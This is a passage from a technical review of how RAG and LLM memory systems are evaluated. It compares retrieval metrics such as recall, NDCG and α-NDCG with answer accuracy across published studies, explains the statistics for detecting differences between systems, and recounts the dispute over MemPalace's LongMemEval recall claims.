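The first two rows correspond to Kendall's tau of about −0.5 for the retriever's score and +0.3 to +0.4 for GROGU. GROGU clearly captures something about the reader, but less than these correlations suggest, because the retriever's score always favours the retrieved passages and so had to be wrong most of the time in this test. The last row, calculated from the published counts, shows that the opposite rule, never favouring the retrieved passages, would have beaten GROGU.

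Better evidence that GROGU is useful comes from using it to choose training examples for a model that rewrites users' questions before the search. This raised answer accuracy by up to 9.4 points without any human labels.

*Less is More for RAG* (2026) ranks passages by a similar signal and drops any that don't reduce the reader's uncertainty by at least a set amount. This takes $N+1$ runs of the reader for $N$ candidates. Like eRAG and UDCG, it can undervalue two passages that help only in combination, because it tests each passage alone. Confidence is also a flawed signal because a convincing distractor can make the reader more certain of a wrong answer.

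*Practical RAG Evaluation* (Dallaire, 2025) proposes a simpler metric, which adds up the graded usefulness of the retrieved passages, regardless of order, and divides by the highest total possible from the candidates. The main score leaves out distractors because, Dallaire argues, strong readers increasingly resist them. In Luo and colleagues' test of newer readers, distractors did have fairly small effects, though not zero. But Dallaire's evidence that the metric predicts outcomes is that it rises along with recall when a reranker is added, which compares it with another retrieval score rather than with answer accuracy.

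### Nugget coverage across 15 retrieval systems

The most favourable evidence for retrieval metrics comes from tests on long answers. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) combined each of five retrievers with one of two rerankers or none, which gave 15 retrieval systems. They used each system with four report-writing pipelines, all with Llama 70B as the reader. Two of the pipelines are versions of GPT-Researcher, one that searches with only the user's question and one that adds two more queries. The third, Bullet List, writes ten queries and extracts facts from the results. The fourth, built with LangGraph, looks for gaps in what it has found and searches again.

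The questions come from two 2024 TREC tasks. NeuCLIR has 19 detailed report requests over news in Chinese, Persian and Russian, and the RAG track has 55 shorter questions over web pages. The answer score is nugget coverage, and a nugget counts only if the report cites a document that contains it.

The researchers scored the retrieved lists by ordinary relevance and by nuggets. Their main nugget metric, α-NDCG, gives a document less credit for nuggets that earlier documents already covered. If $c_{n,i}$ is the number of documents above rank $i$ that contain nugget $n$, the gain at rank $i$ is

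$$g_i=\sum_{n\,\in\,d_i}(1-\alpha)^{c_{n,i}}$$

The metric then discounts and normalises these gains as NDCG does. This table gives Pearson correlations with the report's nugget coverage. The topic-level columns pool every combination of question and retrieval system, and the system-level columns use the averages of the 15 systems:

| Task | Pipeline | Topic: α-NDCG | Topic: relevance NDCG | System: α-NDCG | System: relevance NDCG |
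|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR | GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| NeuCLIR | GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| NeuCLIR | Bullet List | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| NeuCLIR | LangGraph | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| RAG track | GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| RAG track | GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
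| RAG track | Bullet List | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

For single topics, α-NDCG consistently predicts coverage better than relevance NDCG does, and by a wide margin on the detailed NeuCLIR requests. This makes sense, since ten documents that repeat one fact are all relevant but cover little of a report. The advantage mostly disappears when whole systems are compared. With one query on NeuCLIR, relevance NDCG correlates with coverage at 0.14 across topics and 0.85 across systems. Samuel and colleagues conclude that coverage metrics are more robust, but their topic-level results support this better than their system-level results do. Two other nugget metrics did somewhat better than α-NDCG with one query on NeuCLIR, at 0.83 and 0.88.

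On NeuCLIR the correlation weakens as the pipeline writes more of its own queries. The coverage scores suggest that this is because extra queries make up for some of what a weak retriever misses, as they did for search agents on BRIGHT-PRO. Replacing plain BM25 with a merged ranking from three retrievers and a Qwen3 reranker raised coverage from 0.449 to 0.611 with a single query, but only from 0.570 to 0.597 with Bullet List and from 0.490 to 0.546 with LangGraph. Extra queries don't guarantee better reports, though, since the single-query pipeline had the highest coverage of the three with the stronger retrieval.

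The weakening is less certain on the RAG track. With three queries, one of the 15 systems has a coverage of 0.263, while the others range from 0.512 to 0.620, so that run may have failed. Without that system, the correlation for α-NDCG rises from 0.40 to 0.70, about the same as with one query. The Bullet List correlation of 0.87 is also doubtful, because the coverage scores printed in the paper give 0.52. The same calculation reproduces the published α-NDCG figures for both GPT-Researcher pipelines on this task.

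Some of the agreement follows from the scoring rules. A report gets credit for a nugget only if it cites a document that contains it, and it can only cite documents that the retriever found. When the researchers used an evaluator that doesn't require citations, the α-NDCG correlations on NeuCLIR fell from 0.81 to 0.68 with one query and from 0.49 to 0.31 with three. For the RAG track, Llama 70B both wrote the reports and decided which documents contain which nuggets.

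In a further test with ten video retrieval systems, α-NDCG had a correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy of the articles' claims, but −0.58 with the articles' coverage. Coverage was between 87% and 91% with every system, probably because the reader already knew about the major news events. The paper counts this test as support for its main result because of the correlation with accuracy, but the correlation with coverage is a counterexample.

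### Weak retrievers, strong retrievers and chance

With only 15 systems, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The correlation for the single-query pipeline on NeuCLIR is well above that, but it depends on four weak systems with an α-NDCG below 0.585: the three that start from BM25, and PLAID-X, a dense retriever, without a reranker. Among the other 11, the correlation with coverage is −0.14 for α-NDCG and 0.25 for ordinary NDCG with nugget labels, and neither differs significantly from zero.

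This doesn't mean that retrieval stops mattering once it is good. Differences between strong retrievers are small, and an evaluation with few questions can't measure their effect on answers precisely. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the systems' true accuracies and $e$ the random error in each measured accuracy. If retrieval success fully determined true accuracy, the system-level correlation would still be only about

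$$r\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

If $a_1-a_0=0.4$ and success rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, $s$ is 4 points. A test of 500 questions has an error of about 2.2 points, which gives a correlation of 0.87. If the success rates vary by only 3 points, $s$ is 1.2 points and the correlation drops to 0.47. Testing all systems on the same questions reduces the error, but the error is much larger to begin with in a test of 19 or 55 questions.

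The favourable and sceptical results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Ban and colleagues found a very high system-level correlation using thousands of questions and retrievers of very different quality. Ghosh and colleagues found that NDCG couldn't predict answer quality, but they had only 18 questions.

A retrieval score far below the others is good evidence against a retriever, particularly if the system searches once with the user's own question. A lead of two or three points in NDCG is weak evidence for choosing one strong retriever over another. A developer choosing between strong retrievers needs to compare the answers the system gives with each, on enough questions to detect a difference of about one point.

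## Experiments that separate the retriever from the reader

Comparing complete systems shows a developer which one answers best, but it doesn't show whether the retriever or the reader made the difference. To find out, researchers remove one component, replace it with a perfect one, or keep it fixed while they change the other:

| Design | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | What the reader already knows or can guess |
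| Gold evidence | How well the reader answers when retrieval can't fail |
| One saved set of results, several readers | Differences between readers on those contexts |
| Several retrievers, one reader | Differences between retrievers for that reader |
| Full grid of retrievers and readers | Whether the best retriever depends on the reader |

### No retrieval and gold evidence

He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, compared 11 memory systems with plain RAG over the raw conversations. They also tested the readers with no history, with the whole history, and with only the labelled evidence. These are the accuracies for two of the readers:

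| Benchmark | Reader | No retrieval | Whole history | Plain RAG | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | Qwen3.5-4B | 9.0% | 58.6% | 70.2% | 73.4% |
| LongMemEval-S | Qwen3.6-27B | 9.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.6% |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Qwen3.5-4B | 20.9% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Qwen3.6-27B | 25.6% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 72.9% |

Each PersonaMem-v2 question has four options and concerns a preference that the user has only implied. Guessing would score 25%, so the readers' scores without the history reflect essentially no knowledge. The 9% on LongMemEval-S probably doesn't reflect knowledge either, because a reader may get the false-premise questions right by replying that it has no such record.

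Plain RAG scores 3 to 7 points below gold evidence on LongMemEval-S and 22 to 26 points below it on PersonaMem-v2. Treating that gap as the gain available from better recall would be an overestimate, because gold evidence removes distractors as well as restoring what the retriever missed. In the whole-history column, the prompt contains all the evidence, yet accuracy on LongMemEval-S is about 15 points lower than with gold evidence.

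With $A$ as accuracy with normal retrieval and $A_{\text{gold}}$ as accuracy with gold evidence, the gap splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{gold}}-A=(A_{\text{gold}}-a_1)+(1-h)(a_1-a_0)$$

Better recall can reduce only the second part, assuming $a_1$ and $a_0$ stay the same. For GPT-4o with LongMemEval's best design, perfect recall would have closed only about half of the 20-point gap.

A reader can answer more accurately with retrieved passages than with gold evidence if the retriever finds a necessary passage that the labels omit.

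### When the model also builds the memory

A memory system can retrieve only what it has written to its store. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole process, from writing entries to answering questions, with 20 models and 61,210 questions about users and how an assistant should work with them. In the gold condition, the model answers from the labelled memory entries. In the full pipeline, the same model reads the conversations one session at a time, extracts entries, updates the store, selects up to 16 entries for each question and answers from them.

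Gold accuracy ranged from 78.7% to 96.3%. In the full pipeline, accuracy averaged 47.7% for the 16 open-weight models and 57.4% for the four proprietary ones, 42.9 and 33.9 points below their respective gold averages. Tao and colleagues warn against attributing these gaps to any one stage, because they reflect extraction, updating, retrieval and answering together.

Separate tests of the stages suggest that much of the loss happens early, during extraction. The open-weight models extracted only 15% of the labelled entries on average, and the proprietary ones 18%. When the models could select from a complete store, making as many selections as a question had evidence entries, they found 51% and 55% of the evidence, respectively. But answer accuracy can be much higher than extraction recall. Kimi K3 extracted 19% of the entries and still answered 74.9% of the questions correctly, presumably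 because many entries aren't needed for any question.

Gold accuracy can also rank readers in the wrong order. Here are two models from the same family:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with gold memories | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Evidence found in a complete store | 32.1% | 51.6% |
| Refusals in the full pipeline | 16.2% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy in the full pipeline | 43.6% | 38.1% |
| Correct and supported by the retrieved entries | 31.7% | 34.2% |

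Qwen3.5-9B is better than the smaller model at finding and using evidence, but it refuses to answer far more often when the evidence looks insufficient. Every question in the benchmark has an answer, so a lucky guess earns credit that a refusal never can. The gold condition hides this difference in refusals because it always includes the evidence. Qwen3.5-9B scores higher if correct answers must also be supported by the retrieved entries.

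He and colleagues used two gold conditions to separate losses in the store from losses in the search. The reader received either the original conversation turns that contain the evidence or the memory entries made from those turns. A lower score with the entries means writing the memory damaged the information. This happened with SimpleMem, OpenViking and Memory-R2 when Qwen3.5-4B was the reader. In one conversation, a user mentions that 500 points at a shop are worth a $5 discount. Memory-R2 stored the points and the discount but dropped the amount, so no retriever could have recovered it from the store.

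Two other systems, MAGMA and LightMem, scored nearly as well when given the stored entries as when given the original turns, but much worse in normal use. Their stores kept the evidence, but their searches often failed to return it.

### One supplied list for every reader

The TREC RAG track separates retrieval from answering in its task structure. The 2025 edition that Upadhyay and colleagues describe had 105 requests, each a few sentences long, and four tasks:

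- Retrieval: return a ranked list of 100 passages.
- Augmented generation: write a cited answer of up to 400 words from a ranked list that the organisers supply.
- Retrieval-augmented generation: do both, with any retriever and reader.
- Relevance judgment: grade how fully passages cover a request.

Relevance judgment was new in 2025. The first edition, in 2024, had the other three tasks and used short, keyword-style queries.

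To make the supplied list, the organisers merged the top 1,000 results from SPLADE-v3 with the top 1,000 from a dense retriever, applied two rerankers in turn and kept 100 passages. Everyone in the second task starts from these same strong results, though entrants can presumably still choose which of the 100 passages go into the prompt. The task doesn't show how well a reader would perform on weak results. If a team uses the same reader for the second and third tasks, the difference between its scores shows how its own retriever compares with the organisers'.

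### Is the bottleneck retrieval or reading?

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used questions that require two to four facts from different news articles. Across 2,255 questions, the top ten results included at least one required fact for 82% of questions (any-evidence recall@10), but every required fact for only 19% (all-evidence recall@10).

They then gave samples of these questions to several readers under two conditions. In one, the reader received every article that contained evidence, plus 20 others. In the other, it received the top chunks from a search of all 609 articles. The 20 extra articles make the comparison fairer than gold evidence alone would, because the reader still has to find the facts among other text.

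| Reader | Questions | Evidence articles and 20 others | Top 10 chunks | Top 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 86.0% | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 82.0% | 48.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 78.0% | 44.0% | 66.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88.5% | 52.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 54.0% | 41.5% | 52.0% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 200 | 48.2% | 28.5% | 28.5% |

The results for the first four readers support the paper's title. These readers answer well when the evidence is certain to be present, and much worse with ten retrieved chunks. Nemotron is a counterexample. In the 50-question sample, going from 10 chunks to 200 raised all-evidence recall from 28% to 90%, but Nemotron's accuracy didn't change. The extra text seems to have cancelled out the benefit of the extra evidence.

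The size of the bottleneck also depends on the prompt's instructions. The scores above come from a prompt that requires citations. Without that requirement, GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.0% with the evidence articles and 47.5% with ten chunks, so the gap grew from 12.5 to 27.5 points.

Banerjee and colleagues point out that the two conditions draw on different sets of articles. The gap therefore includes the difficulty of finding a few articles among 609, so it isn't a pure comparison of retrieval with reading. All-evidence recall doesn't cap accuracy here either. With ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 30 of the 50 questions correctly, although the chunks held complete evidence for only 14, so it answered at least 16 correctly with some of the labelled evidence missing.

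A cleaner experiment in the same paper changed only the search index. The questions were about research papers and identified each paper by an author's name or a few words of its title, but the indexed paragraphs often contained neither. The researchers added the paper's title to each of its paragraphs in the index and kept the reader's prompt format the same. All-evidence recall@10 rose from 43.5% to 61.0%, and all five readers scored higher on the answerable questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, four gained between 0.10 and 0.13, and Nemotron gained 0.03, which is well within the margin of error.

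An overall average can hide the retriever's effect. In an earlier test on these papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.60 with 11 whole papers in the prompt and 0.59 with three paragraphs retrieved from them. On the 38 questions that had an answer, it scored 0.59 with the whole papers and 0.51 with the paragraphs. On the 12 that had no answer, it scored 0.58 with the whole papers and 0.83 with the paragraphs, because refusing was correct for those questions and a reader that lacks the evidence tends to refuse.

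### Changing only the order of the context

Banerjee and colleagues also tested reranking while keeping the set of retrieved chunks fixed. They hid facts in long book texts, retrieved enough chunks to include all the evidence, and gave the reader those chunks in either the retriever's order or a reranker's order. Recall was 1 with both orders. Across four readers and five context sizes, accuracy was higher with the reranker's order in 15 of 20 cases, equal in three and lower in two.

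Each case had only eight questions, so one answer changes the score by 12.5 points. Across all cases, 114 of 160 answers were correct with the retriever's order and 137 with the reranker's. That difference is large, but every case used the same eight questions, so it is much weaker evidence than it would be from 160 independent questions.

The result doesn't contradict Cuconasu and colleagues, who found that order hardly mattered among five passages, because the contexts here held between 176 and 920 chunks. In the longest context, covering all the evidence took all 920 chunks in the retriever's order, but only the top 149 after reranking.

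Reranking can lower accuracy when it changes which passages the reader receives as well as their order. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy on 500 questions was 65.2% with the top five passages from a dense retriever and 58.2% with the top five from a cross-encoder. In the paper's ranking test, the cross-encoder and a language-model reranker had the same NDCG@10 (0.706). But when the researchers added altered passages to the question-answering collection, accuracy was 54.0% with the cross-encoder and 65.6% with the language-model reranker.

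### The full grid

Testing several retrievers with one reader shows which is best for that reader. The result may not carry over to another. Here is an invented example, in which retriever B finds the evidence more often than A but also returns harder distractors:

| | Retrieval success, $h$ | Accuracy, small reader | Accuracy, large reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever A | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
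| Retriever B | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The distractors don't affect the large reader. Its $a_1$ is 0.88 and its $a_0$ is 0.28 with either retriever, so B's higher recall raises its accuracy by 6 points. The small reader's $a_1$ drops from 0.80 with A to 0.67 with B, and its $a_0$ from 0.20 to 0.17, so its accuracy is 6 points lower with B despite the higher recall. Averaged over the two readers, the retrievers look equally good, even though the choice changes each reader's accuracy by 6 points. A developer who tested only with the small reader would choose A and, after upgrading to the large reader, get accuracy 6 points lower than with B.

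The interaction measures how much the effect of changing the retriever depends on the reader:

$$I=(A_{B,\text{large}}-A_{A,\text{large}})-(A_{B,\text{small}}-A_{A,\text{small}})$$

The interaction here is $0.06-(-0.06)=0.12$. If it were zero, three cells of the grid would be enough to predict the fourth. Assuming zero here gives a prediction of $0.76+0.62-0.68=0.70$ for B with the large reader, which is 12 points too low.

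He and colleagues report a real grid as a check on their plain RAG baseline. Each embedding model below supplies the dense half of the same hybrid search, and the same reranker orders the results:

| Benchmark | Reader | BGE-Large | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | Qwen3.5-4B | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| LongMemEval-S | Qwen3.6-27B | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Qwen3.5-4B | 38.0% | 37.4% |
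| PersonaMem-v2 | Qwen3.6-27B | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| MINT-Eval | Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9% | 25.3% |
| MINT-Eval | Qwen3.6-27B | 25.2% | 25.8% |

On all three benchmarks, BGE-Large is ahead with the small reader and behind with the larger one. This reversal may be chance rather than a real interaction, because the margins are small and the five embedding models in the grid make ten possible pairs. If all the differences were random, there would be roughly a one in four chance that some pair reversed in the same direction on all three benchmarks.

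Larger differences between retrievers were more stable. On LongMemEval-S, hybrid search beat dense search, which beat BM25, with both readers. The gap between hybrid search and BM25 was 6.8 points with the small reader and 9.4 with the larger one.

Memory systems need a different grid, one that tests each combination of the model that builds the memory and the model that answers from it. When Qwen3.5-4B replaced Qwen3.6-27B in both roles, LightMem's accuracy on LongMemEval-S fell by 21.2 points, compared with 7.4 for plain RAG, which uses no language model to build its index. Because both of LightMem's models changed at once, these scores can't show whether the smaller model wrote a worse memory or made worse use of it.

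He and colleagues therefore built each memory with three models and had all three answer from each version. Changing the builder noticeably changed the scores. With the memory fixed, switching to a weaker reader also lowered many systems' scores more than it lowered plain RAG's. Mem-T and Memory-R2 were exceptions. They always build their memories with their own trained models, so only the reader changes, and on LongMemEval-S their scores fell by 4.0 and 7.2 points with the smaller reader, no more than plain RAG's.

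### How large a difference has to be

All of these designs compare accuracies measured on a limited number of questions. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 70% on 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of 4.0 points. GPT-5 with ten chunks scored 60% on only 50 questions, so its margin is nearly 14 points.

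A comparison of two systems can be more precise if both answer the same questions. Suppose that out of 500 questions, only system A gets 40 right and only system B gets 25 right. On the other 435, both are right or both are wrong, so those questions say nothing about which system is better. A leads by 15 questions, or 3 points. If the systems were equally good, the 65 questions that separate them should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With $b$ and $c$ as the two counts,

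$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{40-25}{\sqrt{65}}=1.86$$

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.06, so two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. An exact calculation gives 0.08. The margin of error on the 3-point lead is 3.1 points. If the two systems had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the margin would have been 5.8 points.

The same calculation applies to He and colleagues' comparison of plain RAG with SimpleMem on LongMemEval-S. With Qwen3.6-27B as the reader, plain RAG led by 4 points. The published percentages imply that plain RAG correctly answered 60 questions that SimpleMem missed, and SimpleMem correctly answered 40 that plain RAG missed. The p-value is 0.046 by the formula and 0.057 by the exact calculation, so even a 4-point lead on 500 questions is of borderline statistical significance. The systems also succeed on partly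 different questions. When the researchers let SimpleMem search the original conversations as well as its memory, its accuracy rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, above plain RAG's 77.6%.

An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference of the same size. If the errors in the two comparisons are independent, the margin of error on their difference is about 1.4 times as large, so detecting the interaction takes about twice as many questions. Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Among 20 independent comparisons of equally good systems, an average of one will reach p < 0.05 by chance.

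Detecting a one-point difference between strong retrievers takes far more questions than most of these benchmarks have. If the two systems' results differ on 13% of questions, as in the invented example, a one-point lead needs about 5,000 questions to reach p = 0.05. An experiment needs about 10,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference. The test accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, so a different answer judge could still change the result.

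## How memory and RAG benchmarks report the two scores

Most published comparisons of memory systems are less controlled than these experiments. Researchers usually test several complete systems and report a retrieval score beside an answer score, but companies often publish only one.

### Does the best retriever also give the best answers?

Lv, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *All-Mem*, tested seven systems with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. They counted recall by dialogue turn on LoCoMo and by session on LongMemEval-S:

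| System | LoCoMo: recall@5 | LoCoMo: NDCG@5 | LoCoMo: accuracy | LongMemEval-S: recall@5 | LongMemEval-S: NDCG@5 | LongMemEval-S: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-Mem | 46.6% | 41.0% | 54.6% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 60.2% |
| Mem0 | 38.7% | 32.1% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 87.1% | 55.8% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 35.8% | 44.4% | 87.4% | 85.5% | 54.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 42.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 53.2% |
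| A-Mem | 31.9% | 28.8% | 40.7% | 81.4% | 78.2% | 50.4% |
| Plain dense search | 28.1% | 26.2% | 37.9% | 71.8% | 69.6% | 45.8% |
| MemGPT | 24.5% | 21.0% | 33.2% | 70.2% | 67.4% | 42.8% |

Recall and accuracy rank the seven systems in the same order on each benchmark. NDCG gives that order too on LongMemEval-S, but on LoCoMo it puts Mem0 fourth, although Mem0 is second in accuracy. Scores aren't comparable between benchmarks, as Lv and colleagues warn. All-Mem's recall is twice as high on LongMemEval-S, where it has to find the right session among about 50, but its accuracy is only 6 points higher.

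Recall and accuracy agree more closely than one would expect from samples of this size. LightMem and HippoRAG 2, for example, differ by one point of accuracy on 500 questions. The paper also tests seven reduced versions of All-Mem. Ranking these and the full system by recall gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except for one neighbouring pair on each benchmark. Using the same questions for every system removes some of the noise, but results this regular still need to be reproduced.

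The picture is less tidy in Bian, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RealMem*. Their benchmark has over 2,000 dialogues in which a user pursues several long projects, such as a fitness plan, and the questions arise in the course of the work. In one of their tests, each memory system's results pointed back to the original sessions, and the reader received the top five:

| System | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | NDCG@10 | Answer score, GPT-4o-mini | Answer score, GPT-4o |
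|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Memory | 0.634 | 0.702 | 0.565 | 0.539 | 0.567 |
| Mem0 | 0.606 | 0.652 | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.609 |
| A-Mem | 0.576 | 0.724 | 0.521 | 0.504 | 0.606 |

Graph Memory has the highest recall@10 and NDCG. It gives the best answers when GPT-4o-mini is the reader, but the worst when GPT-4o is. Bian and colleagues describe its NDCG as matching its superior answers, which is true only with GPT-4o-mini. A-Mem has the highest recall@20, but 15 points of that recall come from sessions ranked 11th to 20th, which the reader never received. The paper doesn't report recall@5, which would have measured retrieval for the context the reader did receive.

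Cherif (2026), in *AgentMemBench*, compared five ways of managing a conversation's history, with a small reader (Qwen2.5-7B) and 491 questions from three datasets:

| Method | LoCoMo: recall@5 | LoCoMo: F1 | MultiDoc2Dial: recall@5 | MultiDoc2Dial: F1 | MSC: recall@5 | MSC: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense search of past turns | 0.573 | 0.112 | 0.939 | 0.181 | 0.864 | 0.177 |
| Summaries | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.897 | 0.181 | 0.766 | 0.185 |
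| Recent turns only | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.758 | 0.180 | 0.644 | 0.186 |
| Recent turns and web search | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.742 | 0.178 | 0.644 | 0.187 |
| Graph of people and things | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.563 | 0.164 | 0.519 | 0.172 |

On LoCoMo, only dense search finds much of the evidence, and its F1 is more than twice that of any other method. On MSC, a set of chats between people with assigned personas, dense search has by far the best recall but only the fourth-best F1. The top four F1 scores are within 0.01 of each other on 104 questions, so their order means little. Cherif reports that dense search leads on every measure of quality, which is true of the averages over the three datasets but not of each dataset.

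### Systems that rewrite what they store

To compute recall, software has to match each retrieved item to a labelled one. This is easy if the system stores the original turns, because each turn keeps its ID. Many memory systems write new entries instead. Suppose that in turn 12 a user books a dentist's appointment for Tuesday at 10, and in turn 87 moves it to Thursday at 3. A memory system might merge these into one entry: "Dentist's appointment moved from Tuesday at 10 to Thursday at 3." The entry answers the question "When is my appointment?", but its ID doesn't match the ID of either labelled turn, so recall by ID is zero.

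One solution is to trace each entry back to its source, as Bian and colleagues did, but this excludes systems that keep no such link. MemoryOS stores memory in pages that don't map to sessions, so it has no recall score, although it gave the best answers of the four systems when readers received memory entries instead of sessions.

Cherif lets a summary inherit the IDs of all the turns it condenses, so a summary can get credit for evidence it has lost. "The user rescheduled a dentist's appointment" would count as finding both turns, even though it omits the new time. This may explain some of the high recall for summaries in the table above. Web results, by contrast, come from outside the conversation and have no ID, so they can't count as hits even if they contain the answer.

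*OmniMemBench* (2026) ignores IDs and scores the content. Its conversations include images, audio and video, and each question comes with a list of clues, the pieces of information needed to answer it. A judge model, GLM-5.2, decides which clues appear in the retrieved entries and which entries contain information relevant to a clue:

$$\text{Clue coverage}=\frac{\text{clues found in the retrieved entries}}{\text{all clues}}\qquad\text{Entry relevance}=\frac{\text{relevant retrieved entries}}{\text{all retrieved entries}}$$

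Clue coverage is a form of recall, and entry relevance is a form of precision. If the clues are the original appointment and the new time, the merged dentist entry covers both, so coverage is 1. If the system retrieves that entry with four entries about other matters, relevance is 0.2. The vague summary would get no credit for the new time.

These results use ten retrieved entries and Gemini 3 Flash as the reader. In the "captions" versions, a model described each media file in text before storage, and in the "raw" versions the system indexed the file itself.

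| System | Clue coverage | Entry relevance | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, captions | 0.769 | 0.342 | 0.606 |
| Multimodal RAG, captions | 0.767 | 0.343 | 0.603 |
| AUGUSTUS, captions | 0.668 | 0.417 | 0.520 |
| Multimodal RAG, raw | 0.718 | 0.328 | 0.476 |
| AUGUSTUS, raw | 0.637 | 0.409 | 0.464 |
| A-Mem, captions | 0.701 | 0.451 | 0.438 |
| Mem0, captions | 0.517 | 0.303 | 0.273 |

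Plain RAG has both the best coverage and the best answers. The rank correlation with the answer score is 0.82 for coverage and 0.04 for relevance. With only seven systems, 0.82 is barely significant at the 5% level. However, in all six setups tested with 5 to 20 entries, retrieving more entries also raised both coverage and answer scores, while relevance fell. A developer who chose the number of entries by relevance would therefore retrieve too few.

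The new measures agree fairly well with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for coverage and 0.79 for relevance (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They rank six other setups in exactly the same order as ID-based recall and precision do. For the seven setups above, the rank correlation with the ID-based scores is 0.79 for coverage and only 0.21 for relevance. *OmniMemBench* attributes such differences to entries that paraphrase or merge evidence, which ID matching misses.

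Scoring content has drawbacks too. GLM-5.2 judges both the retrieved entries and the answers, so its mistakes could make the two scores agree more than they should. Ten entries may also be ten sentences in one system and ten long passages in another, and longer entries can hold more clues.

### The MemPalace dispute

MemPalace is an open-source memory system that stores conversations word for word and files them under "wings" and "rooms", following the ancient memory-palace technique. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that it launched in April 2026 and collected more than 47,000 GitHub stars in two weeks. Its best-known result was 96.6% on LongMemEval.

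That figure is any-evidence recall@5 for sessions. For each of the 500 questions, the project's script ranks the sessions in the history and checks whether at least one labelled session is in the top five. It doesn't generate or grade answers. The script also calculates the stricter all-evidence recall, but the project published the any-evidence score.

The project's first comparison tables listed this recall in the same column as other products' answer accuracy. MemPalace has kept one of those tables as a record, with notes on the other products' numbers. Mastra's 94.87% was the share of answers judged correct with GPT-5-mini as the reader. Supermemory's figure of about 99% was also answer accuracy, from an experimental ensemble of 8 or 12 agents. The figures of about 85% for Mem0 and Zep had no published source.

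MemPalace's *History, Corrections, and Public Notices* (2026) lists the project's corrections by date. On April 7, founders Milla Jovovich and Ben Sigman withdrew several claims after users challenged them. The compression it had called "lossless" was lossy and reduced recall@5 to 84.2%. The 34% gain credited to the palace structure came from restricting the search to the right wing and room, a standard filter in vector databases.

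A week later, after a user's detailed audit, the maintainers removed the mixed comparison tables and two perfect scores. The system had reached 100% recall on LongMemEval with a language model as reranker, but the final gain, from 99.4% to 100%, came from inspecting three wrong answers. The 100% on LoCoMo came from retrieving up to 50 sessions per question and reranking them. LoCoMo's conversations have only 19 to 32 sessions, so the search returned every session, and a random search would have done equally well.

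MemPalace's README now labels the 96.6% as retrieval recall. It also gives 98.4% for a version with extra ranking rules, measured on 450 questions the developers hadn't used for tuning. The maintainers decline to compare the system with other products and write that placing recall next to answer accuracy "is not an honest comparison". The README still doesn't specify that R@5 means any-evidence recall.

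One user reproduced the 96.6% score on an Apple M2 Ultra in under five minutes, and the project later reproduced it on Linux. Dey and Viradecha attribute the score to storing the full text and searching it with the default embedding model of ChromaDB, an ordinary vector database. Using the room structure to boost results lowered recall to 89.4%.

WPP's *Inside the MemPalace* reaches a similar conclusion about the structure using different data. On RAGBench, MemPalace had a recall@5 of 83.8%, compared with 84.8% for plain vector search. WPP also infers that the project's 96.6% is probably overstated, but a lower score on another benchmark can't show that.

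Dey and Viradecha then repeat the original mistake. Their comparison table lists Mastra's 94.9% and Supermemory's 99% as recall@5, and they state that the table compares recall@5 throughout. They also argue that storing full text far outperformed extracting facts, citing scores of 96.6% for MemPalace and about 49% for Mem0. The 49% is almost certainly answer accuracy, in which case the comparison doesn't support their argument. They put MemPalace's answer accuracy at about 67.2%, without describing the reader or the judge. That is above 49% but far below the 93.4% they report for Mem0's newer version.

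### Why any-evidence recall comes out so high

If a retriever picks five sessions at random from a history of 50, it has a 10% chance of including the evidence session for a question that has only one. For a question with three evidence sessions, it has a 28% chance of including at least one, but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including all three.

Now take a retriever that puts each evidence session in the top five with probability $p=0.8$. For a question with $m$ evidence sessions, and treating them as independent,

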